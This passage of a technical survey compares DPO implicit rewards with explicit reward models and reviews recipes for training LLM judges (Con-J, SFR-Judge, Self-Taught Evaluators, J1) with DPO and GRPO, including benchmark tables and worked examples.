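They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find in large networks. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid cycle as the preferred output and an invalid route as the rejected one. On 200 new networks, implicit rewards picked the valid cycle 99.3% of the time and an explicit reward model 98.0%. But the model behind the implicit rewards wrote no valid cycles itself when given one attempt per network.

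### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues instead propose an explanation based on how training on one pair changes the scores of other answers. An explicit reward model computes its score from a single vector, its internal state after reading the prompt and the answer. A training step raises a new answer's score if that answer's vector is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. These vectors largely encode meaning, so training on a preferred answer also raises the scores of its paraphrases.

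An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the exact words matter as well. Suppose the preferred answer contains a token v, and a new answer contains a token u at a point where the model's internal state is similar. Training on the preferred answer then changes u's contribution to the new answer's reward in proportion to:

ρ = 1[u = v] − π(u | v's context) − π(v | u's context) + Σ π(w | u's context) × π(w | v's context)

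The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and some third word 0.1 in both contexts, the sum is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the preferred answer contains "yes", ρ is 0.42 for "yes", −0.48 for "sure" and only −0.08 for an unrelated word with a probability near 0. The synonym loses most because it is a likely alternative to "yes" in the same position. For tokens in the rejected answer the signs are reversed, so synonyms of rejected words can gain.

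Under stricter assumptions, Razin and colleagues prove that implicit rewards do not generalise to tokens that did not appear in training. The theorem assumes that every answer is a single token, that training changes only the model's output layer and leaves its internal states fixed, and that both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly. With a small enough learning rate, implicit rewards are then exactly 50% accurate on pairs of unseen tokens, however long training lasts. This is because each training pair changes only the output vectors of its own two tokens. The probabilities of unseen tokens change only because all probabilities must sum to 1. This changes every unseen token's probability by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal. An explicit reward model can still rank such tokens correctly if its internal states separate good answers from bad ones.

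Longer answers and full training made the result worse. The team trained four small models to prefer agreeing with statements from the Persona dataset. The preferred answers used wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones used wordings such as "My judgement: no". The team then tested paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". With the original wordings, explicit reward models and implicit rewards were both always right, even on new statements. With the paraphrases, explicit reward models were still always right, but implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

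A grader that had learned nothing about the new words would have scored about 50%. The models scored 2%, which means they nearly always preferred disagreement. This can happen under the formula when synonyms of preferred words lose probability and synonyms of rejected words gain it. The experiment is artificial, with 80 training statements and a few stock phrases, but the result held for other learning rates and values of β.

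Razin and colleagues also trained models to say whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. These models ranked the paraphrases perfectly. The weakness therefore comes from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own words, so it need not affect a judge that reads the answer and then gives a verdict.

### New wording and new subjects

The same team then ran a more realistic comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. For UltraFeedback, the tests of new wording used paraphrases and French and Spanish translations of the test answers, all written by GPT-4.1. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

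| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models did better on new wording, but implicit rewards did as well or better on new subjects. After training on chat, implicit rewards scored 73.7% on RewardBench's mathematics problems, compared with 51.3% for explicit reward models, and 83.0% compared with 75.4% on its code problems, while the two tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, implicit rewards again scored higher on code, with 74.0% compared with 60.4%, but both kinds scored below 50% on chat. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage.

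RewardBench's mathematics problems tested how well implicit rewards trained on mathematics handled new wording. Implicit rewards scored 73.7% on these problems after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on RewardMATH, another set of mathematics problems. This suggests that they had learned surface features of RewardMATH.

The ten-point gap on UltraFeedback's own test pairs seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding of almost no difference on familiar data. The amount of training data may be the reason. Lin's team trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which cover many more ways of wording an answer than a few thousand pairs do. With the smaller set, even unseen answers from the same dataset may be worded too differently from the training answers for implicit rewards to rank them well.

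Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the gap, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that neither accounted for it. An implicit reward depends on the model's internal states throughout the answer, not just at the end, but an explicit reward model that averaged the states across the answer still behaved like an ordinary explicit model. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but implicit rewards computed without a reference model still behaved like ordinary implicit ones.

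### Scoring single steps

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a developer can also use the score of each token to look for where an answer goes wrong. *From r to Q* (2024) gives an early example with a DPO-trained version of Pythia 2.8B. The researchers altered a summary so that it named a more senior position and a higher salary than the original. The scores of the altered words stood out, while those of the other words hardly changed. This single example doesn't measure how accurately the method finds errors.

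*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applied the idea to mathematics. Models that score each step of a solution usually need labels for every step, which are expensive. The researchers instead trained implicit rewards on labels for whole solutions, then split each solution's reward into rewards for its steps. Their method beat a strong one that creates step labels automatically, and used less than 1/38 as much training data. One version learned from single solutions marked right or wrong, so it needed no preference pairs.

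Recent work casts doubt on these step scores. DPO constrains only the total for the whole answer, so if a three-step solution should earn 0.6, scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 satisfy the loss as well as 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the split between steps can therefore reflect formatting or other accidents of the training data. *Se-DPO* (2026) offers some support. It tracked the size of token scores during training and found only limited overlap between the top 20% of tokens at earlier points and at the end, so which tokens look most important depends partly on when training stops.

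Gao and colleagues kept the log-ratio but changed what it learns. Their method divides the sum at each point in a solution by the number of tokens so far, and trains this average to predict whether the finished solution will be correct. Every partial solution then has its own target. They compared the methods on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can locate wrong steps in mathematical solutions. The solutions there have a different format from the training data. The scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines two kinds of accuracy:

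| Base model | DPO | Right/wrong labels for whole solutions | Target at every point | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

On three of the four base models, DPO's implicit rewards were worse at locating errors than the explicit model, and the new training target removed the deficit. The methods differed much less at picking the best of several complete solutions in the familiar format. With Qwen3-8B, the chosen solution was correct 46.7% of the time using the DPO rewards, 46.8% using the new method and 47.3% using the explicit model. A DPO model can therefore be adequate for choosing between whole solutions but poor at finding the mistake in one.

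### Labelling new training pairs

Implicit rewards can also supply labels for further training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a grader picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B and eight answers per prompt. After ordinary DPO, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds raised it to 13.86% with an explicit reward model as the grader, but only to 11.13% with implicit rewards.

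Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had much more success with implicit rewards, using a method called DICE that they describe in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a new preference pair. After each round, DICE recomputes the reward using the newest policy, with its predecessor as the reference model. Lin's team kept the reward from the first DPO model throughout.

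DICE also makes two corrections. It subtracts a small penalty for every character, because otherwise the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. It also mixes in some of the original preference pairs so that the model doesn't train only on its own labels. The penalty had the larger effect. One round without either correction raised Zephyr-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 12.69% to 13.32%, a gain about as small as in Lin's experiment. With the penalty alone, the win rate rose to 18.88%.

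As a baseline, Chen and colleagues used the same chat models as prompted judges, which rated each answer from 0 to 5. The table shows length-adjusted win rates in percent:

| | Zephyr-7B, DICE | Zephyr-7B, prompted judge | Llama-3-8B, DICE | Llama-3-8B, prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.69 | 12.69 | 18.20 | 18.20 |
| Round 1 | 19.03 | 15.36 | 25.08 | 20.30 |
| Round 2 | 20.71 | 14.14 | 27.55 | 21.80 |
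| Round 3 | 14.02 | 13.95 | 20.61 | 16.86 |

Over the first two rounds, a model's implicit rewards were clearly more useful than its written ratings. Chen and colleagues suspect that a six-point scale is too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good. An implicit reward is continuous, so it almost never produces a tie.

In a separate test on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, implicit rewards matched GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data matched them 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 pairs matched them 65.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards have an advantage on text the model wrote itself. But GPT-4o is also a prompted judge, so the test measures agreement with another model rather than correctness.

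In the third round, DICE lost most of its gains with both models, and the prompted judge's results fell as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that reusing the same prompts in every round may be the cause, but they did not test this.

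## Training a judge on pairs of good and bad judgements

A DPO-trained judge learns from pairs of judgements that nobody has to write by hand. Developers take pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled and have a language model judge each pair several times. Judgements that match the label become preferred outputs, and the others become rejected ones.

### One comparison, step by step

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this recipe to turn Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, into a judge called Con-J. An invented comparison shows how it works.

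The question is how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. Answer 1 is just "2 hours 25 minutes", which is correct. Answer 2 reasons that 14:40 to 17:40 is 3 hours, subtracts 35 minutes and gets 2 hours 35 minutes. A human rater marked answer 1 as better.

The model reads the protocol, the question and both answers, and writes eight judgements, which differ because of random sampling. Suppose that five choose answer 1, two choose answer 2, and one hits the length limit before it reaches a verdict. Four of the eight might look like this:

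| | Rationale | Verdict | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Answer 2 makes a mistake: 3 hours minus 35 minutes is 2 hours 25 minutes. | 1 | Good |
| J2 | Both answers are correct, but answer 1 is more concise. | 1 | Good |
| J3 | Answer 2 shows its steps, so it is more helpful. | 2 | Bad |
| J4 | (a long analysis that breaks off) | None | Bad |

The sorting depends only on the verdict, so J2 counts as good even though its rationale is false. J4 counts as bad because it has no verdict. When Ye and colleagues did not treat judgements without a verdict as bad, Con-J's outputs kept getting longer during training.

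The five good and three bad judgements then form pairs, such as J1 with J3. Ye and colleagues give a maximum of four pairs from eight samples, which suggests that each judgement goes into only one pair. That would make three pairs here. But the algorithm in their paper pairs every good judgement with every bad one, which would make 15.

Finally, DPO trains the model on the pairs. With β = 0.1, the pair of J1 and J3 might develop like this:

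| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of J1 (good) | −32 | −30 |
| Log-probability of J3 (bad) | −28 | −36 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.31 |

At the start, the model was about 55 times as likely to write J3 as J1, but later it was about 400 times as likely to write J1 as J3.

Con-J's training also includes an SFT term to limit displacement. Ye and colleagues set its weight to one millionth, so in this example it adds only 0.00003 to the loss. They chose the smallest weight that kept the implicit reward of good judgements from changing much. All of Con-J's judgements follow the same template, and a larger weight quickly made that template more likely, which could have harmed the judge.

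### Hints for unanimous samples

The recipe yields no pair when all eight verdicts agree, which happens often. If the model judges a comparison correctly 95% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight verdicts will be right (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Comparisons it gets wrong 95% of the time are just as likely to yield no pair, even though the model most needs to learn from them.

Ye and colleagues therefore also give the model a hint, telling it which answer is better, and ask for a judgement to match. A true hint produces a good judgement and a false hint a bad one, so every comparison yields at least one pair. Con-J's training adds such a pair for every comparison, including those where the eight samples already disagreed. Training omits the hint, so the model learns to produce the good judgement from the ordinary prompt.

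A drawback of hints is that the model is given the verdict before it writes the rationale. Even when the hint is true, the rationale may justify the verdict without naming the real difference between the answers. In the train example, a model that failed to detect the arithmetic mistake could still follow the hint by writing a rationale that favors answer 1 for being short.

### DPO compared with imitation

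Ye and colleagues trained separate judges for text creation, mathematics and code on about 120,000, 50,000 and 50,000 comparisons. One person labelled each comparison and another checked the label. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out comparisons:

| | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on good judgements only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
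| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J without the SFT term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Explicit reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

SFT improved the untrained model by less than two points in each domain, while the full recipe improved it by 19, 22 and 8 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two methods reward. One good judgement might find a logical error in answer 1 and choose answer 2, while a good judgement of another comparison might find an error in answer 2 and choose answer 1. These judgements share almost all their wording, so a model can reduce its SFT loss considerably by learning the wording without learning to find the error. DPO contrasts two judgements of the same comparison. Wording that they share contributes little to the margin, which therefore depends mostly on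 the part that decides the verdict.

Hints accounted for much of the gain on text creation and mathematics. The SFT term made a difference only on mathematics. Without the term, displacement was also worst on mathematics, where the average implicit reward of good judgements on the test set was −2.37, compared with −0.73 for text creation and −0.46 for code. A 3.7-point gain is still surprisingly large for such a tiny term, and part of it may be chance variation between training runs.

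The explicit reward model is the fairest baseline, because Ye and colleagues trained it from the same model and on the same comparisons as Con-J. Con-J was significantly more accurate than this baseline only on text creation. GPT-4o had never trained on these raters' preferences, so its low score on text creation reflects their particular taste more than its ability as a judge. A version of Con-J trained on public data scored closer to GPT-4o. It was more accurate on UltraFeedback (73.0% against 72.2%) and less accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset (68.4% against 69.6%).

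### Three kinds of pairs in SFR-Judge

Wang and colleagues used the same basic recipe on a larger scale for SFR-Judge. They collected cases from 17 human-labelled datasets and five model-labelled ones, covering ratings and classifications as well as choices between two answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 judgements for each case. All three judges learned from these judgements, so the 8B and 12B judges learned from a larger model, whereas Con-J learned from its own judgements. The resulting 680,000 preference pairs are of three kinds.

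About 70% of the pairs contrast a full judgement that has the right verdict with one that has the wrong verdict, as in Con-J. Another 15% contain only verdicts. To make these, the team deleted the rationales from full judgements and changed the protocol to ask for a verdict alone. In a verdict-only pair for the train comparison, the preferred output would be "1" and the rejected output "2".

Verdict-only pairs give a more direct signal because the log-probability of a judgement is a sum over all its tokens. The margin of 1.0 in the example above requires the log-probability gap between J1 and J3 to widen by 10. If each judgement has 50 tokens, shifting their log-probabilities by 0.1 per token in opposite directions is enough, and the model can do that by changing how it phrases rationales while hardly changing the probability of its verdict. In a verdict-only pair, all of the change must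 come from the verdict. If the model starts with a probability of 0.60 for "1", the right verdict, and 0.40 for "2", widening the gap by 2 raises the probability of "1" to 0.92.

The remaining 15% reverse the task. The model is given the protocol, the request and a correct judgement, and must reconstruct the answers that were judged. The preferred output is the original answers, and the rejected output is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attempt to reconstruct them. Wang and colleagues call this response deduction and intend it to teach the judge what answers with a particular grade look like.

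They add an SFT term here too, but with much more influence than in Con-J. It is the negative log-probability of the preferred output divided by the combined length of prompt and output. If J1 and its prompt have 300 tokens together, the term is 30 / 300 = 0.10, compared with a DPO loss of 0.31. (The paper prints the DPO part of the formula without its logarithms, presumably by mistake.)

To find out what each ingredient contributes, Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the 8B judge. The table shows averages over seven tests with two answers, two classification tests and four rating tests:

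| Training | Two answers, accuracy | Classification, accuracy | Ratings, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, no verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, no response deduction | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| Everything | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

As with Con-J, SFT did little for choices between two answers. But SFT alone produced most of the improvement in ratings, perhaps because a rating scale is partly a convention that a model can copy from examples. Training on verdict-only pairs added 4.6 points on choices, more than any other step, even though the judge wrote a rationale before its verdict in these tests. Response deduction added 0.6 points on choices and slightly lowered the correlation for ratings.

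Which model writes the bad judgements also matters. In an earlier experiment, an 8B judge averaged 78.8% on choices when the teacher wrote both judgements in each pair, and 77.6% when the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the bad ones. With the weaker model's bad judgements, the judge also changed its verdict more often when the two answers swapped places. This is probably because DPO can widen the margin by learning to tell the two models' styles apart. Response deduction has this weakness by design, which may be why it contributed so little.

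### How SFR-Judge compares with other judges

All three finished judges had a higher average than GPT-4o on choices between two answers, but only the 70B judge also kept up with it on classification and ratings:

| | RewardBench | Two answers, average | Classification, average | Ratings, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-8B | 88.7 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |
| SFR-Judge-12B | 90.3 | 81.5 | 84.1 | 0.70 |
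| SFR-Judge-70B | 92.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 0.76 |
| Con-J (public version) | 87.1 | 75.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 84.6 | 76.8 | 85.5 | 0.75 |

Some of SFR-Judge's lead over GPT-4o in choosing the better of two responses comes from tests related to its training data. That data included datasets from the teams that built two of the seven tests, PreferenceBench and EvalBiasBench. On PreferenceBench, SFR-Judge-8B scored 94.4% and GPT-4o 78.6%. On the other five tests, the 8B judge averaged 77.4%, only slightly ahead of GPT-4o's 76.5%, while the 70B judge kept a clear lead at 81.7%. GPT-4o did better than all three SFR-Judge models on LFQA, where experts compared long answers to complex questions.

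The 8B judge gained much more from training than the 70B judge. Before training, with the same prompts, the 8B and 70B models averaged 71.3% and 80.8% on the tests with two answers. Training brought the 8B judge level with its teacher, the original 70B model. The 70B judge started from that same model, learned from its own judgements and improved by 3.5 points. Copying the teacher's good judgements had brought the 8B model to only 73.2%, so it needed the contrast with bad judgements to catch up.

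### Comparisons without human labels

Both recipes depend on labelled comparisons, which are expensive and go out of date as models improve. Meta's *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids human labels by producing a worse answer on purpose.

They took 20,582 requests that call for reasoning from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each one, the chat model Mixtral 8x22B wrote an ordinary answer, then a closely related request with a different meaning, and a good answer to that new request. They used this second answer as the worse answer to the original request. In the train example, the new request might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and travels for 2 hours 25 minutes. The correct answer to that question, "At 17:05", would be a poor answer to the original.

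The resulting answer is fluent and on topic, so a judge has to detect that it does not fit the request. After one round of training, judges trained with the altered requests scored 83.8% on RewardBench, while those trained with answers that Mixtral was directly asked to make bad scored 80.7%.

The labels can still be wrong, because Mixtral's ordinary answer counts as the better one even when it gets the original question wrong. In the next step, a model writes 15 judgements of each comparison, and the team randomly keeps one of those whose verdict matches the expected label. If none matches, the team discards the comparison. This removes some wrong labels, but also some comparisons that are correctly labelled and too hard for the current judge.

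The judge, which started as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, went through five rounds. Mixtral wrote the judgements for the first round, and from then on the judge from the previous round wrote them. Each round restarted training from the original model. RewardBench accuracy developed as follows:

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |

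The same procedure with human-labelled comparisons from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, reached 87.0% after four rounds, so human labels were not necessary for a high score on this benchmark. But the gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, many of which include a polished answer that ignores part of the request, much like the training comparisons. On its reasoning questions, accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although all the training requests involved reasoning. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, it rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

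All five rounds of training the Self-Taught Evaluator used SFT, so its rise to 88.3% is not evidence for DPO. Wang and colleagues, the SFR-Judge team, describe it as a mixture of SFT and DPO, but they tested a later version, based on Llama 3.1, which scored 90.0% on RewardBench. That version presumably added DPO, which is easy to do because the judgements with wrong verdicts that SFT discards can serve as rejected outputs.

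SFT on good judgements added less than two points to a 7B model in the Con-J experiment, but 8.5 points to a 70B model in the first round of this study. The Con-J result therefore doesn't show that SFT generally adds little. Because the two studies differ in model size, training data and tests, we can't tell which of these explains the larger gain.

### Right verdicts with wrong rationales

The recipe checks only whether the verdict matches the label, so it treats good judgements as bad when the label is wrong. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the Con-J paper, contains an example. The question was which date falls 30 days before 12 August 2021. Con-J preferred the answer 13 July to the answer 12 July and praised its date calculation. The paper marks this verdict as incorrect, but 13 July is the right date. In training, the recipe would have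 used this judgement as a rejected output.

Correct verdicts reached by luck are probably more common. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 60% of its judgements and always gives the right verdict in those, while in the other 40% its reasoning is worthless and it picks between two answers at random. Then 80% of its judgements have the right verdict, and a quarter of those have worthless reasoning. With five equally likely ratings, only a fifth of the judgements with worthless reasoning would have the right verdict, and they would make up about 12% of all judgements with the right verdict. Choosing between two answers, the most common format, therefore lets through the most bad reasoning.

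Training can still improve rationales on average. In this example, three quarters of the preferred judgements contain sound reasoning and none of the rejected ones do. But when a judgement such as J2 is the preferred output, DPO makes the judge more likely to call a wrong answer correct and to base its decision on conciseness.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests how often this happens. They had GPT-4o inspect 12,000 of Con-J's training pairs in mathematics and kept the 9,050 in which GPT-4o agreed with the good judgement's verdict. In 35% of these, GPT-4o found a fault in the rationale or did not find that it clearly supported the verdict. Many of the faults were probably minor, since any rationale that got less than full marks counted.

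Ye and colleagues also tracked Con-J's rationales as its training in mathematics progressed from 2,000 to 64,000 pairs. GPT-4o rated how correct each rationale was and how well it agreed with the verdict. As the judge became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but agreed less with its verdicts. They suspect that training on verdict labels alone improves a judge's choices faster than its reasoning.

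Six graduate students then rated judgements of 100 mathematics comparisons, with three ratings for each judgement. Average correctness was 2.95 out of 5 for the untrained model and 3.47 for Con-J, a significant improvement. Agreement with the verdict fell from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. GPT-4o's ratings moved in the same direction, but 100 comparisons are weak evidence for such a small drop. The more serious problem is that the typical rationale was still only partly to mostly correct after training.

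Rationales that disagree with the verdict usually don't indicate which answer is better. They include praise for "the answer" without identifying it, or list faults in both. In one case, soldiers had to build a 2,000-metre line and had averaged 350 metres a day for three days. To finish in two more days, they needed to average 475 metres a day. Answer 2 gave this figure, but answer 1 gave 700. Con-J chose answer 2, but its rationale described answer 1 as accurate and didn't mention the miscalculation. When GPT-4o rated the agreement between rationale and verdict as low, only 59.9% of Con-J's verdicts were right, compared with 85.0% overall. An evasive rationale is therefore a useful sign that a person should check the verdict.

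The verdict may also depend little on the rationale. Ye and colleagues trained a version of Con-J that gives only verdicts, and its accuracy of 72.6%, 84.1% and 71.0% in the three domains did not differ significantly from that of the full judge. They suggest that the answers already contain the reasoning a judge needs. Rationales did, however, make Con-J less likely to adopt biases planted in its training data. Wang and colleagues found that SFR-Judge-8B lost only about one point when it chose between answers without writing a rationale. When it rated answers without one, its correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.68 to 0.58. A judge that scores a single answer has no second answer to compare it with, so working through the criteria in writing may help more.

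Wang and colleagues did not check whether the rationales in their training data supported the verdicts. They argue that this did no harm, because SFR-Judge's rationales scored well on MetaCritique, a test in which GPT-4 breaks a rationale into simple statements and checks whether each is true. The share of true statements was 83.0% for the 8B judge, 89.2% for the 12B judge and 93.1% for the 70B judge. Human-written critiques scored 83.2%, and the later version of the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 77.6%.

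These figures are good evidence that the recipe does not fill rationales with false claims, at least in large models. They do not show whether the rationales support the verdicts. Every statement in a rationale can be true while the rationale omits the mistake that should decide the case, as Con-J's did for the soldiers. A second MetaCritique score measures how much of GPT-4's own critique a rationale covers, and it was only 64.5% for the 8B judge and 70.5% for the 70B judge. The test also paired each question with a single answer, so it does not show how the judges explain a choice between two. GPT-4 may also check hard cases poorly. In Ye and colleagues' study, the related model GPT-4o agreed moderately well with the students about correctness overall, but hardly at all on comparisons it had itself judged wrongly.

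One possible remedy is to check the rationales before training. Ye and colleagues tried this with the pairs GPT-4o had inspected. They trained one judge on 3,181 pairs in which the good judgement's rationale had full marks, and another on 3,181 pairs in which that rationale had less than full marks. The first judge was more accurate (67.6% compared with 64.3%), and its rationales were slightly more correct (4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.15). But its rationales were no more consistent with its verdicts than the other judge's were, and slightly less consistent than the untrained model's.

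## DPO and reinforcement learning compared for training judges

Reinforcement learning trains a judge on judgements it has just written, and rewards those with the right verdict. In tests using the same model and the same comparisons, it usually produces a more accurate judge than DPO, though sometimes by only a point. DPO takes less compute, and several recent training recipes still use it as one stage.

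### Rewarding a correct verdict

In the train comparison from the previous section, five of the judge's eight judgements had the right verdict. Under GRPO, a program checks each verdict against the label and gives these five a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0.

GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each of the five correct judgements has an advantage of 0.77 and each of the other three has −1.29. The update makes the correct judgements more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The updated judge then writes new judgements for the next comparisons.

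The reward needs only a label, so nobody has to write an example rationale. But it doesn't penalise false rationales, and neither does the sorting of judgements for DPO. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *J4R* that GRPO treats a whole output as a single action, so every token in a judgement shares the same advantage. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train judges, and criticises it for giving no direct guidance at the points where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria.

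A teacher often still writes some rationales for a short round of SFT before the reinforcement learning. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) used 707 judgements by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for this. Its Llama-3-8B judge scored 68.8% on RewardBench untrained, 80.8% after reinforcement learning alone and 84.1% with the teacher's examples first, so most of the gain did not depend on the teacher.

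Developers can also base the reward on other things, with mixed results. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for badly formatted output, and without this penalty their 32B judge's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 79.4%. When they made the reward depend on the gap between the two answers' scores, the judge drifted towards extreme scores and its accuracy fell by about three points.

### What each method learns from

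The two methods can use the same labelled comparisons, but they do different things with them:

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Pairs of judgements written before training | Judgements the current judge has just written |
| Use of the label | Sorts judgements into preferred and rejected | Sets the reward of each judgement |
| What training increases | The margin between the two judgements in a pair | The share of correct verdicts, if that is all the reward measures |
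| Main cost | Writing the judgements once | Writing new judgements at every step |

Displacement is also less of a risk under GRPO. If probability moved to a judgement with a wrong verdict, the judge would eventually write that judgement and get no reward.

DPO has an advantage over GRPO on cases that the judge almost always gets wrong. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly each method updates the model on a training case. For GRPO the strength is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of a correct verdict. The strength is 0.5 when p is 0.5, about 0.22 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and 0 when the judge is always right or always wrong. For DPO it is the factor σ(−m) in the gradient, which is close to 1 for a pair the model has badly wrong. If a hint or a teacher supplies a correct judgement, DPO can learn from a case the judge never gets right by itself, whereas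 GRPO can't learn from that case until the judge happens to sample a correct verdict.

Generating text throughout training takes a lot of compute. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives SFT and GRPO training times for judges that reason before the verdict. SFT took two or three passes through the data, at about 10 hours each on 8 GPUs, or 160 to 240 GPU-hours. GRPO worked best after 100 to 200 steps, at about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 GPUs, or 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours. DPO takes more compute than SFT because it processes two judgements per case and needs a reference model, but like SFT it doesn't generate text during training.

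### Head-to-head tests

Huang and colleagues trained the same judges both ways. For DPO, they trained a second model, the critic, which reads a comparison together with a given verdict and writes a rationale for it. When the judge was right, the critic wrote a wrong judgement to serve as the rejected output. When the judge was wrong, the critic wrote a correct one to serve as the preferred output. Every comparison therefore yields a pair, as with Con-J's hints. Both methods started from the 707 teacher judgements and used HelpSteer2. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent:

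| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| DPO, pairs from the judge's own samples | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| DPO, pairs completed by the critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

GRPO scored 0.9 and 2.0 points higher than DPO, which is less than either method gained over the untrained model. The judges in the table had first learned from shortened versions of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When Llama-3-8B first learned from the full reasoning instead, DPO scored higher, at 81.4% against GRPO's 78.7%.

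Such small gaps may not be reliable, because some of the published figures look like copying errors. GRPO and a related algorithm, Reinforce++, have identical scores for Llama in every category of RewardBench. PPO did much worse than GRPO, but its scores for Qwen match those of SFT in every category.

Meta's J1 project provides the other close comparison. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs. They compared them with EvalPlanner, a judge that had learned from the same pairs in two rounds of DPO. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench both test judges on answers that are objectively right or wrong. The table shows results in percent for judges based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

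| | PPE, accuracy (mean of both orders) | PPE, consistent accuracy | PPE, verdict changes with order | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 52.7 | 37.3 | 25.7 | 30.3 |
| J1, each pair in one order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 |
| J1, extra reward for consistency | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 |

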